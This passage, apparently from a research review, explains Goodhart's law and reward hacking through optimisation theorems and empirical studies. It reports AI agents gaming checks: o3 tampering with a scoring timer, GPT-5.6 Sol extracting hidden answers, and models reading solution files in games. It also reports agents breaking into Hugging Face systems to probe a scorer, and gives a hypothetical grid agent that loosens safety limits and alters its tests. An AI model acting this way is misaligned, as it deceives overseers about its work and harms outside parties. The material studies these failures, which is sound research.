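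For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve was d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning required more divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak and to decline from it. Larger chatbots gained less because they were already better, but they peaked at a similar divergence. Karwowski and colleagues note that the decline was gentler with larger reward models and more training data.

In these experiments, a penalty on divergence could limit how far training went. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score that the system reached but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

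Later tests have supported the general pattern of these formulas but changed the details. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found the decline in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, so cutting out the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. The formula for reinforcement learning still fitted well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, and its error was half that of a quadratic function of the divergence. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

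In the newest test, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a law that also accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and their proxies were built from models with 0.6 to 4 billion. For both best-of-n and a method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results and did better than the alternatives they tried.

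All three studies used a model's judgements in place of people's. The curves therefore show how a proxy diverges from another model's judgements as a system optimises it, and people's judgements might give different curves.

The gold score fell even though reward models appeared to have light tails, for which the theorem by Kwa and colleagues predicts steady improvement. They suspect that the error isn't independent of quality, because people tend to dislike text that exploits a reward model's mistakes. Alternatively, the reward models in the 2022 experiments may have had heavier tails than the open-source ones.

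### What the metric leaves out

A metric measured without error can also fail, because it covers only part of what people care about. Suppose a school has 100 hours to divide between what a test covers and everything else. The value of each part is the square root of the hours spent on it, so the first hours spent on a part add more value than the last ones.

| Hours on tested material | Hours on everything else | Test metric | Total value |
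|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the school starts with 20 hours on tested material, raising the metric also serves the goal at first. Once tested material takes up more than half the hours, each extra hour on it adds less to the tested part of the goal than it takes from the rest, but the metric keeps rising until no hours are left for anything else.

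*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy includes only some of the attributes. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute outside the proxy is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

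How bad the result is depends on how far the attributes omitted from the metric can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes people's welfare below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough and that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. This happens whichever attributes the designer measures and however the system searches.

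A website that recommends content illustrates the problem. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy because well-being is hard to measure. As the system maximises this proxy, the total value to the designer rises, levels off and then falls below where it started. Choosing any other two attributes also leads to a loss.

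The theorem depends on competition between the measured and unmeasured goods. A thermostat, for example, can keep a room at the set temperature without harming the family's friendships. One solution is therefore to forbid the system from changing anything the metric doesn't measure, so that every gain in the metric is a real gain. But the system then has to recognise what its designer left out.

A person could also keep replacing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this isn't always safe, because a system might destroy a great deal of something unmeasured for a tiny gain in the metric before anyone can react. The only guaranteed protection against such a system is to switch it off immediately. If the system never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough, a person can guarantee steady improvement by measuring whatever currently matters most relative to the resources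 it uses, and updating the metric as that changes.

### Walking along the fence

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, counting later steps for less. Multiplying each frequency by the corresponding reward and adding the results gives the policy's return. Each policy corresponds to a point in a space, a reward function is a direction, and a policy's return depends on how far it lies in that direction. The possible policies fill only part of the space, a solid with flat faces, since no policy can, for example, spend all its time in two places.

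Suppose a woman wants her friend to get as far north as possible but tells him to go as far north-east as he can. The two directions are 45 degrees apart. At first he walks north-east across an open field, and every ten metres take him about seven metres north. Then he meets a fence that runs 20 degrees south of due east. He can still make progress north-east by following it, because every ten metres along the fence take him 4.2 metres further in that direction, but they also take him 3.4 metres back south.

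Training follows a similar path. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the first steps raise both returns. When the policy reaches a face of the solid, it continues in whichever permitted direction raises the proxy most, which may lower the true return. A fall in the true return is less likely if the angle is small and more likely as training continues, because the policy reaches more faces and has to turn further from the direction of the proxy.

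Karwowski and colleagues tested how common this is by running 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, including grids, cliffs and branching trees. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true return fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. Agents that discounted the future heavily were less affected. The percentage includes every drop, however small, and depends on how the researchers drew the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often deployed systems fail in this way. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without an unusual environment or a deliberately bad proxy.

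They also derive a rule for when to stop training, which requires the designer to know the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as the policy's direction differs from the proxy's by more than 90 degrees minus that angle, because beyond that point some reward the designer might have meant would start to fall. In the example, the largest angle is 45 degrees, so the limit is also 45 degrees. The fence runs 65 degrees away from north-east, so the friend should stop when he reaches it.

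Stopping early can miss real gains. If the woman had wanted her friend to go east, which is also 45 degrees from north-east, following the fence would have taken him 9.4 metres closer to her goal for every ten he walked. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this drawback. The rule guards against the worst of the possible true rewards, and most of the others would have kept rising. A designer also has to estimate the angle, and if her estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

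### Treating a means as an end

A typical error in rewards learned from people is to treat a means as an end. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even slight confusion between means and ends can be disastrous.

The environment has three states, which we can think of as home, an airport and a beach. A day at home is worth 0, at the airport −1 and at the beach 100. After each beach day, Alice spends about 100 days at home before she can travel again. If she travels whenever she can, she earns 99 points every 102 days, or about 0.97 a day.

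Now suppose an assistant has noticed that Alice often chooses to go to the airport, so it gives each airport day a reward of +1. Under this proxy, travelling to the beach earns 101 points every 102 days, or 0.99 a day, while staying at the airport earns 1 a day. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to keep Alice at the airport forever, which gives her a true reward of −1 a day, the lowest possible. This happens even though the assistant gave the airport only a hundredth of the reward it gave the beach.

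The environment is so sensitive because the state people want is hard to return to, while a state that leads there is unpleasant but easy to stay in. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because its bonus rewards arriving at the airport but never staying there.

Ordinary reward learning can confuse reward with the expectation of later reward. When people compare short clips of behaviour, they tend to favour a clip that ends in a promising position, so their choices reflect the reward they expect later. The standard method assumes they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way and each clip shows a single step, the method learns the value function instead of the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

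Marklund and colleagues prove the disastrous result only for the three-state example. They expect similar trouble wherever both features occur, but leave a general theorem for later. They also concede that their definition of confusing means with ends is probably too strict to fit real reward models exactly.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues show that a designer can rarely find a proxy that is simpler than the goal and whose improvement never makes the goal worse. They call two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises the return from one and lowers the return from the other.

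"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, but the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is safe, because it never scores a plan higher than one the owner prefers, though it sometimes scores the two equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic fails because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

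The safe proxy stops being safe when the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the expected proxy return from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers the expected true return from 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the system can choose any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable (raising the return on one never lowers the return on the other) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. An unhackable proxy is therefore either equivalent to the goal or useless for choosing between policies.

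The argument is simplest if the system can toss a weighted coin at the start to choose which of two policies to follow. Suppose two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and neither reward is constant. They must share a best policy and a worst policy, and mixtures of these two give every level of return in between. Now suppose that under the first reward, some other policy is as good as a mixture with a 40% chance of following the best policy, while under the second it is as good as a mixture with a 60% chance. A mixture with a 50% chance is then better than this policy under the first reward and worse under the second, which contradicts the assumption. Every policy must therefore match the same mixture under both rewards, so the two rankings are identical.

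The theorem also covers policies that randomise at each step, and it still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy or that rarely act at random. If a designer treats broad human values as the true reward, any reward for a narrow task, such as cleaning, is hackable.

But a hackable proxy may never cause harm. The definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true goal, even if the true loss is trivial or training would never find the policies involved. It also counts behaviour that is good for people but scores badly, such as a dishwashing robot abandoning the dishes to solve climate change. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call the standard clearly too restrictive and want a definition that separates reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the goal.

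### How much would a safe objective have to specify?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* approaches the problem by counting information. It assumes that the designer fixes the reward in advance, that the reward depends only on outcomes, and that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for that reward.

The paper's argument starts with the difference between incompetence and misdirected skill. A humanoid robot with an untrained network will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. An extremely capable robot that maximises an arbitrary reward might change the world so much that nobody could live in it. The paper counts a result as catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set somewhere between these two outcomes.

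To keep a capable agent above the threshold, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome highly. But the agent may be unable to reach that outcome, so the proxy needs to pick out another safe one, and then another, like a very long contingency plan. If p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, the theorem gives a minimum for the information the proxy must contain about the true reward:

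information ≥ (1/p) × D

D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold, and the other with a probability slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary objective. D grows as good outcomes become rarer.

How alarming this is depends on the numbers. Suppose p is one in a million, the threshold is 0.5 and the probability for the second coin is 0.01. Then D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which a reward model could easily learn. The paper's prohibitive figure assumes that specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D reflects the information needed to pick out some safe outcome, which is far less than a full description if safe outcomes are fairly common.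 If one outcome in a thousand were safe, about ten bits would be enough.

The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about any other. Real values aren't independent, since someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others. A second theorem assumes that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not at all between them, and the minimum has the same form. The paper argues that realistic generalisation probably won't solve the problem, but it leaves a fuller treatment for later.

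In its example of a catastrophe, an agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when its code passes simulated tests. Most outages happen because a safety system has shut something down, so the agent loosens the safety limits, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but she would also have to foresee every other way to exploit the reward.

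The paper also proves a more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer can supply, optimising some proxy by some limited amount does better than acting without any information, as long as some uninformed policies are really better than others. This again favours keeping the system close to its starting policy or stopping training early, though both also limit how much good the system can do. The catastrophe theorem concerns an agent that maximises a fixed reward perfectly, whereas most developers stop training and then deploy a system that no longer adjusts to that reward. The paper leaves open when such systems are safe.

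### When is a proxy good enough?

Whether a metric parts from the goal depends on which policies it has to compare. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies that behave differently, there is a metric that never misranks two of them and is neither constant nor a restatement of the goal. A step count can therefore be good enough for comparing two finished fitness apps but not for training one, because training compares many more policies.

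*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) offers a standard between these extremes. It corrects a proxy with feedback and guarantees only that the corrected proxy won't misrank its own best policy against the reference policy that serves as the baseline. If the new policy scores higher than the baseline, it is no worse by the true goal. Most people who replace a working system would want at least that much, though the guarantee doesn't ensure that the new policy is anywhere near the best.

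Keeping the trained policy close to the starting policy makes such a standard easier to meet, but closeness has to be measured carefully. Kwa and colleagues mention that Laidlaw and colleagues found penalties on changes in a system's actions ineffective in some cases, and proposed penalising changes in the situations it reaches. For example, a car that differs from its predecessor only by turning the wheel sharply once an hour takes almost the same actions but ends up in very different situations.

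The proxy score can keep rising after training has gone too far, so somebody has to check the policy in another way. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to produce a policy in a safe setting, then validating that policy before anyone relies on it. The acceptable shortfall depends on what the system controls. An app that sends a few pointless reminders to walk can still be worth having, but software that occasionally loosens a power grid's safety limits isn't, even if it performs better on an average day.

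## How do systems trained on metrics exploit them in practice?

In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. Players understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used those points as the reward, assuming that a boat with a high score would also race well. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it drove the boat in circles there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but the program scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

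Nothing in the program's training indicated that the game was a race, so it could not have identified circling the lagoon as a mistake. Language-model agents, by contrast, write and run code to carry out written instructions. These instructions often make the purpose of a task obvious, but the agents sometimes exploit the metric anyway.

### Agents that can read the instructions

OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) summarises tests of o3, a reasoning model, by METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. METR detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts, but the rate varied between tasks. In one task, o3 had to speed up an operation on a graphics chip. In 5 of 24 attempts, it successfully tampered with the scoring function, for example by altering the timer so that it recorded almost no time.

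METR found cheating in nearly every attempt at another task, in which the agent had to speed up a script that trains a model while keeping the resulting parameters almost the same as those of a reference copy. An agent can pass by copying the reference parameters instead of training the model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small independent replication, found that o3 cheated on this task in all ten runs. The overall figure of 1% is therefore a poor guide to how often o3 will cheat on a particular task. In both of these tasks, the agent has to improve a number as far as it can and is able to do so by a shortcut.

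When METR asked o3 whether such behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered that it did not. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the systems are aware that users don't want them to cheat, and cheat anyway. The model's answer is limited evidence for this because it shows only that o3 can classify the behaviour as unwanted when asked. It may not have used that knowledge during the task. METR also examined the reasoning that models wrote while working, which is better evidence because they wrote it before or during the cheating.

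In the replication, an added instruction reduced o3's cheating from ten runs in ten to three in ten, though ten runs are too few to measure the effect precisely. A clear instruction should have stopped it entirely if the models had simply misunderstood what users wanted, so misunderstanding probably explains only some of the cheating.

None of these tests trained the model, so a high score brought o3 no reward. The behaviour presumably came from earlier training, in which shortcuts of this kind sometimes paid off. (Whether such training also changes how a model behaves elsewhere is a separate question.)

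### When cheating decides the result

METR summarises a model's abilities by its time horizon. This is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which made little difference for o3 because it rarely cheated.

METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

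The model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours, at least 23 times as long, if it counts as success. When METR left out the attempts that involved cheating, the estimate was 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Scoring a cheating attempt as zero may understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Giving it full marks overstates the model's ability if cheating was easier than doing the work. Excluding such attempts avoids both errors, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that distinguish a very capable model from a fairly capable one.

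METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead judged the model's abilities using other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Someone who saw only the raw scores could have reached a very different conclusion.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see. If OpenAI and outside testers can catch this, they would probably also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train the model on what its written reasoning looks like, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions. A later model that appears to cheat much less could be more worrying, because it may have learned to avoid detection.

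The following month, the same kind of behaviour affected another company when OpenAI's agents, during a cybersecurity evaluation, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes efforts over several days to get the scorer to accept cheats.

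### Building tests that catch cheating

METR had to find the cheating by examining what its agents had done. Experts take a long time to do this, and other language models do it less reliably. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately included opportunities to cheat, so that a program can record whenever an agent takes one.

The first environments were text versions of games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word. The agent could make normal moves and also browse a simulated set of files. In some games, a file contained the solution. In others, the files included the game's source code, which had a bug the agent could exploit. In two-player games, the agent could find a file with its opponent's instructions, or one that let it insert text into what the opponent read.

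In their first experiments, Roth and colleagues tested GPT-5-Codex, Kimi K2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.1 Pro on three puzzles, each at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder, for example, by allowing fewer guesses. For most models and puzzles, cheating became more common as the puzzle became harder. This matters because developers want to use agents for work that is difficult both to do and to check.

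Instructions reduced cheating, as they had with o3. All five models cheated less when the prompt told them to follow the rules, and even less when it explicitly forbade hacking, but some cheating remained. Pressure had little effect. Roth and colleagues expected more cheating when the prompt threatened to replace a model that lost, but Claude and Gemini cheated less.

They also had models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier games. Qwen and Kimi never cheated in this set-up. The other three often played several games before first using the solution file, and after that almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive", but memory is a simpler explanation for at least part of this pattern, since an agent that remembers where the solution is doesn't need to look for it again. Runs that include one cheat also come disproportionately from the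 models that cheat most, which makes a second cheat more likely even if the first has no effect.

In a test of 12 models on 21 games, the models cheated in an average of 17.2% of runs, where each run was three games in a row. GPT-5.4 cheated least, in 8.5% of runs on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast cheated most, in 28.5%. When they didn't cheat, these two models won about equally often (52.3% and 50.7% of games), so the difference in cheating doesn't seem to come from a difference in skill.

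A low rate of one kind of cheating didn't guarantee a low rate of another. GPT-5.4 never opened the file with the solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 opened the solution file in 10% of runs and read its opponent's instructions in 60%. A developer who tested for only one kind of cheating could easily pick the wrong model. The figures for individual models are rough, since the bug figures come from only about 25 runs each.

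The program can record what an agent did but not why, so it counts any reading of the solution file as a hack, even if the agent was only looking around and ignored the answer. Roth and colleagues accept this loss of detail in return for a count that doesn't depend on anybody's judgement.

### From tests to ordinary work

The 17.2% rate comes from games designed to tempt an agent, with an answer sheet in the next folder, so it doesn't mean that these models cheat that often on the jobs people give them. METR didn't design its tasks to tempt agents, but they were still automatically scored tests.

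Faulty tests can also raise the measured rate of reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, includes nine ambiguous problems. In some, several answers satisfy the description but the tests accept only one, chosen arbitrarily. In others, the tests contradict the description, for instance by expecting a zero where the problem asks for positive whole numbers. Reward hacking was much more common on these problems. An agent can hardly pass such tests without copying the expected outputs into its code or changing the tests. It isn't obvious what the agent should do, because a user might want it to report the contradiction, but an agent that does so fails the test.

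*Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* found that agents cheat even when problems are solvable. In realistic tasks that required agents to make existing software run faster, leading models often failed to improve the code and instead exploited how the benchmark measured speed. This fits Roth and colleagues' finding that difficulty increases cheating, and suggests that the effect isn't limited to games.

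A metric can also mislead when the system does not cheat. METR ran an agent on a small set of real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Tests check what a program does, but its maintainers also need code they can read and change. Training an agent only to pass the tests would not reward it for writing such code.

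These studies don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use. OpenAI found incidents of cheating while monitoring models at work inside the company, and shared them with METR, so the problem isn't confined to tests. But calculating a rate would also require the number of tasks that went well.

### Weak and strong judges

Developers could try to prevent reward hacking by using a better verifier. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps when the verifier is a language model that grades answers against a rubric.

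In one experiment, researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions in medicine and science. Each question had a rubric of weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share that a second model, the verifier, judged the answer to meet. Some training runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades played no part in training. If the verifier's score rose and the panel's didn't, the rubrics therefore couldn't explain the difference.

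With the weak verifier, the reward rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong verifier, the reward and the panel's score stayed close.

To see what the model was learning, the researchers compared each saved version with the one from 25 training steps earlier. They took the criteria that the verifier counted as met only for the later version and calculated what share all three panel members rejected.

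| Verifier and subject | Agreement with panel before training | New passes that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training in medicine, the panel judged nearly two thirds of the weak verifier's new passes to be undeserved. The true share may be higher, since a pass counted as undeserved only if the panel was unanimous. An answer can lose a pass and later regain it, and each regained pass counts as new, so the share of the total gain that was false may differ from two thirds.

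A check before training would have given little warning. When the weak verifier graded the untrained model's medical answers, only about 10% of its judgements were passes that most of the panel would have refused. This is a share of all judgements, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for training, which is a share of new passes. But the rise during training shows that testing a verifier on ordinary answers isn't enough, because training increasingly produces the answers that the verifier gets wrong.

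The panel consists of language models and can make mistakes too, although its members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, gave similar results. With the weak verifier, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising when training ended.

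The verifiers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, a verifier passed an answer that met only part of what the rubric required. For example, it might pass an answer that recommends rest for knee pain but doesn't explain when to see a doctor, though the rubric requires both. In the second, it credited an answer with implying something it didn't state. In the third, it accepted general remarks where the criterion was specific, as when an answer discusses painkillers but doesn't name the side effect asked for. The strong verifier made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore suspect that the mistakes come from rubric grading in general rather than from the weaknesses of one model.

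### When the rubric itself is incomplete

Even a perfect judge would still grade against the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare a model's answers from before and after training with a strong verifier. Judges with the rubric preferred the later answers, while judges without it preferred the earlier ones.

The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant, and their overall quality was lower. Most of the gains came from criteria that check whether the answer includes a particular point. If a rubric lists five such points, a long answer that includes all five but makes three false claims gets full marks unless a criterion covers those claims, while a short answer with four of the points and no errors gets less. The training method allows negative weights for things an answer should avoid, but every weight in these data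 sets was positive.

The evidence for this explanation is only correlational. Answers that gained on these criteria also tended to be longer and make more claims, and the judges without a rubric rated them lower. But the researchers didn't retrain the model on a different kind of rubric to see whether the problem went away. If this explanation is right, a better verifier would reward the padding more reliably.

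### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Programs that check answers in mathematics and code seem safer than language-model judges, but they also accept some wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give an example in which a model sees labelled examples and has to find the rule behind them. The verifier checks only whether the answer gives each example the right label. Models trained with it often skip the rule and list the labels, which earns the full reward. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

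Moya and colleagues analyse what happens when training continues with a verifier like this. They assume that it accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then

correct answers = p × (1 − q)

Suppose the verifier at first accepts 60% of the model's answers, and a quarter of the accepted answers are hacks. The model is then correct 45% of the time. If the acceptance rate rises to 80% and half of the accepted answers are hacks, the model is correct 40% of the time, although its average reward has risen by a third.

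Training maximises the acceptance rate, p, and nothing in the reward limits the share of hacks, q. At the starting point in the example, each extra percentage point of acceptance adds 0.75 points of correctness, and each extra point in the share of hacks removes 0.6. Correctness therefore starts to fall if the share of hacks grows more than 1.25 times as fast as acceptance.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on the share of hacks. The first is that training reinforces accepted answers according to how often the model produces them, so hacks get more reinforcement as they become more common. The second is what they call leakage. A change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may increase the likelihood of hacks even more. For example, learning to produce output in the required format makes correct answers more likely, but it may do more to increase the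 likelihood of wrong answers in the right format. Leakage can also reduce the share of hacks.

In simple simulations, whether training improved correctness depended on how common hacks were at the start. When hacks made up 10% of accepted answers, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose for a while and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. Removing hacks before reinforcement learning begins may therefore help more than removing the same number later.

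In the language-model experiment, a small model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so the model could earn the full reward by copying it. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers that the verifier would reject.

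After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. A model can therefore earn a nearly perfect reward while failing almost completely at the task. The experiment made hacking about as easy as possible, since the model had already practised it and every prompt supplied the wrong answer to copy, so the 2.2% isn't an estimate of what happens in commercial training.

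### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding hacks in the training data if the only information about correctness comes from the verifier. Suppose two developers use the same verifier, but one wants all the digits to be right and the other cares only about the last two. Their models receive the same rewards, so they learn the same things and leave identical training records. Many of the outputs are hacks by the first developer's standard, but none are by the second's. Any detection method that relies on these records must therefore flag both models equally often.

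The theorem also applies to attempts to reduce hacking without knowing which answers are hacks. A correction based only on the record cannot be guaranteed to reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers, because the record would be the same if the hacks and the correct answers were swapped.

Developers usually know more about the task than the verifier's marks show. Mahmoud and colleagues use one source of such knowledge, the model's own reading of the rubric. They give the model the rubric and have it write answers, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. This difference should shrink as the model learns to follow the rubric.

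With the strong verifier, it kept shrinking until training ended. With the weak verifier, it stopped shrinking partway through, within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak verifier's reward kept rising until the end of training, or very nearly, so it gave no sign that training should stop. This doesn't contradict the theorem. The method works only if the model interprets the rubric roughly as its writer intended, and it offers no guarantee when the rubric is incomplete.

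### Audits

Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some of the accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct, then train the system to make the hacks found less likely. If done crudely, this training may also make similar correct answers less likely. In one simulation, hacks and correct answers both became rarer at first.

To avoid this, the researchers remove the part of the correction that would change the verifier's overall acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so if the correction reduces hacks without changing the acceptance rate, correct answers must increase by the same amount. For example, if the verifier accepts 80% of answers and the correction reduces hacks from 30% of all answers to 20%, correct answers rise from 50% to 60%.

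On the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised the model's accuracy on test questions from 2.2% to 97.2%. Auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised it to 95.2%. The audits therefore removed most of the hacking without a better verifier.

The result is encouraging, but the task suited the method. The prompts encouraged one particular hack, copying the hint, so auditing a sample was enough to show what the other hacks looked like. The theorem guarantees success only if the audits cover every hack the model produces. The audits were also always right and took almost no effort, because a program can work out the correct digits. If a program could do this in a real task, developers would use it as the verifier.

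If people have to audit a quarter of the accepted answers, a training run with ten million of them would need 2.5 million audits. If they instead audit a random 1%, an exploit that the model has used 100 times has a 37% chance of escaping every audit. If training reinforces the exploit and the model uses it 1,000 times, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000. Random audits are therefore more likely to catch an exploit as it spreads, provided the auditor recognises it. METR's software reviewers could see that code which passed its tests wasn't good enough to use, but an auditor may easily miss an error that appears only with unusual inputs.

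## Does a system trained on a metric come to pursue that metric?

An agent that gets a better score by tampering with a timer may be pursuing the score, or training may only have left it with a habit of taking shortcuts, which it would follow even where they didn't improve its score. The rule that training uses to adjust a system is compatible with either explanation.

### What the reward does in an update

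When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they try to raise its average reward. In the notation of *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), x is a question, y is an answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and R(x, y) is the reward. For one question, the average reward is

J = Σ π(y|x) × R(x, y)

where the sum covers every possible answer. To find out how to change the model's parameters, θ, we differentiate J. The reward doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change. The slope of π is π times the slope of ln π, which turns the result into an average over the model's own answers. A program can therefore estimate it by sampling an answer and making this change:

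change in θ = α × R(x, y) × (slope of ln π(y|x))

Here α is a small step size, and the slope is the direction that makes the sampled answer more likely. The reward is just a number that multiplies this direction.

For example, suppose a fitness assistant has one parameter, θ, and sends a message with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of ln p with respect to θ is 1 − p. If p is 0.5, the learning rate α is 0.1 and a message earns a reward of 4, θ rises by 0.1 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and p rises to about 0.55. With a reward of 1, p would rise to only about 0.51.

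The reward only sets the size of each training step. The assistant doesn't receive it as an input, and developers can switch off the program that calculates it once training ends. If a different formula gave the same rewards throughout training, and the random choices were also the same, the result would be an identical assistant, so its behaviour in a new situation can't depend on which of the two formulas the designer chose.

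### Turner's argument

Turner (2022) concludes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward is better understood as something that strengthens behaviour than as a goal the system adopts. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward.

Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments, the computations driving the robot's behaviour concern rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has not yet strengthened any tendency to act in order to get button presses. If the robot pressed the button itself, that could also change its goals and leave the rubbish on the floor, so a robot whose goal is tidying has a reason not to press it.

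Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced people who care about other things.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return. They apply to methods that learn the value of every situation, including those in which the agent seizes the reward button. Turner points out that a robot in the real world can't try everything, because some actions would destroy it.

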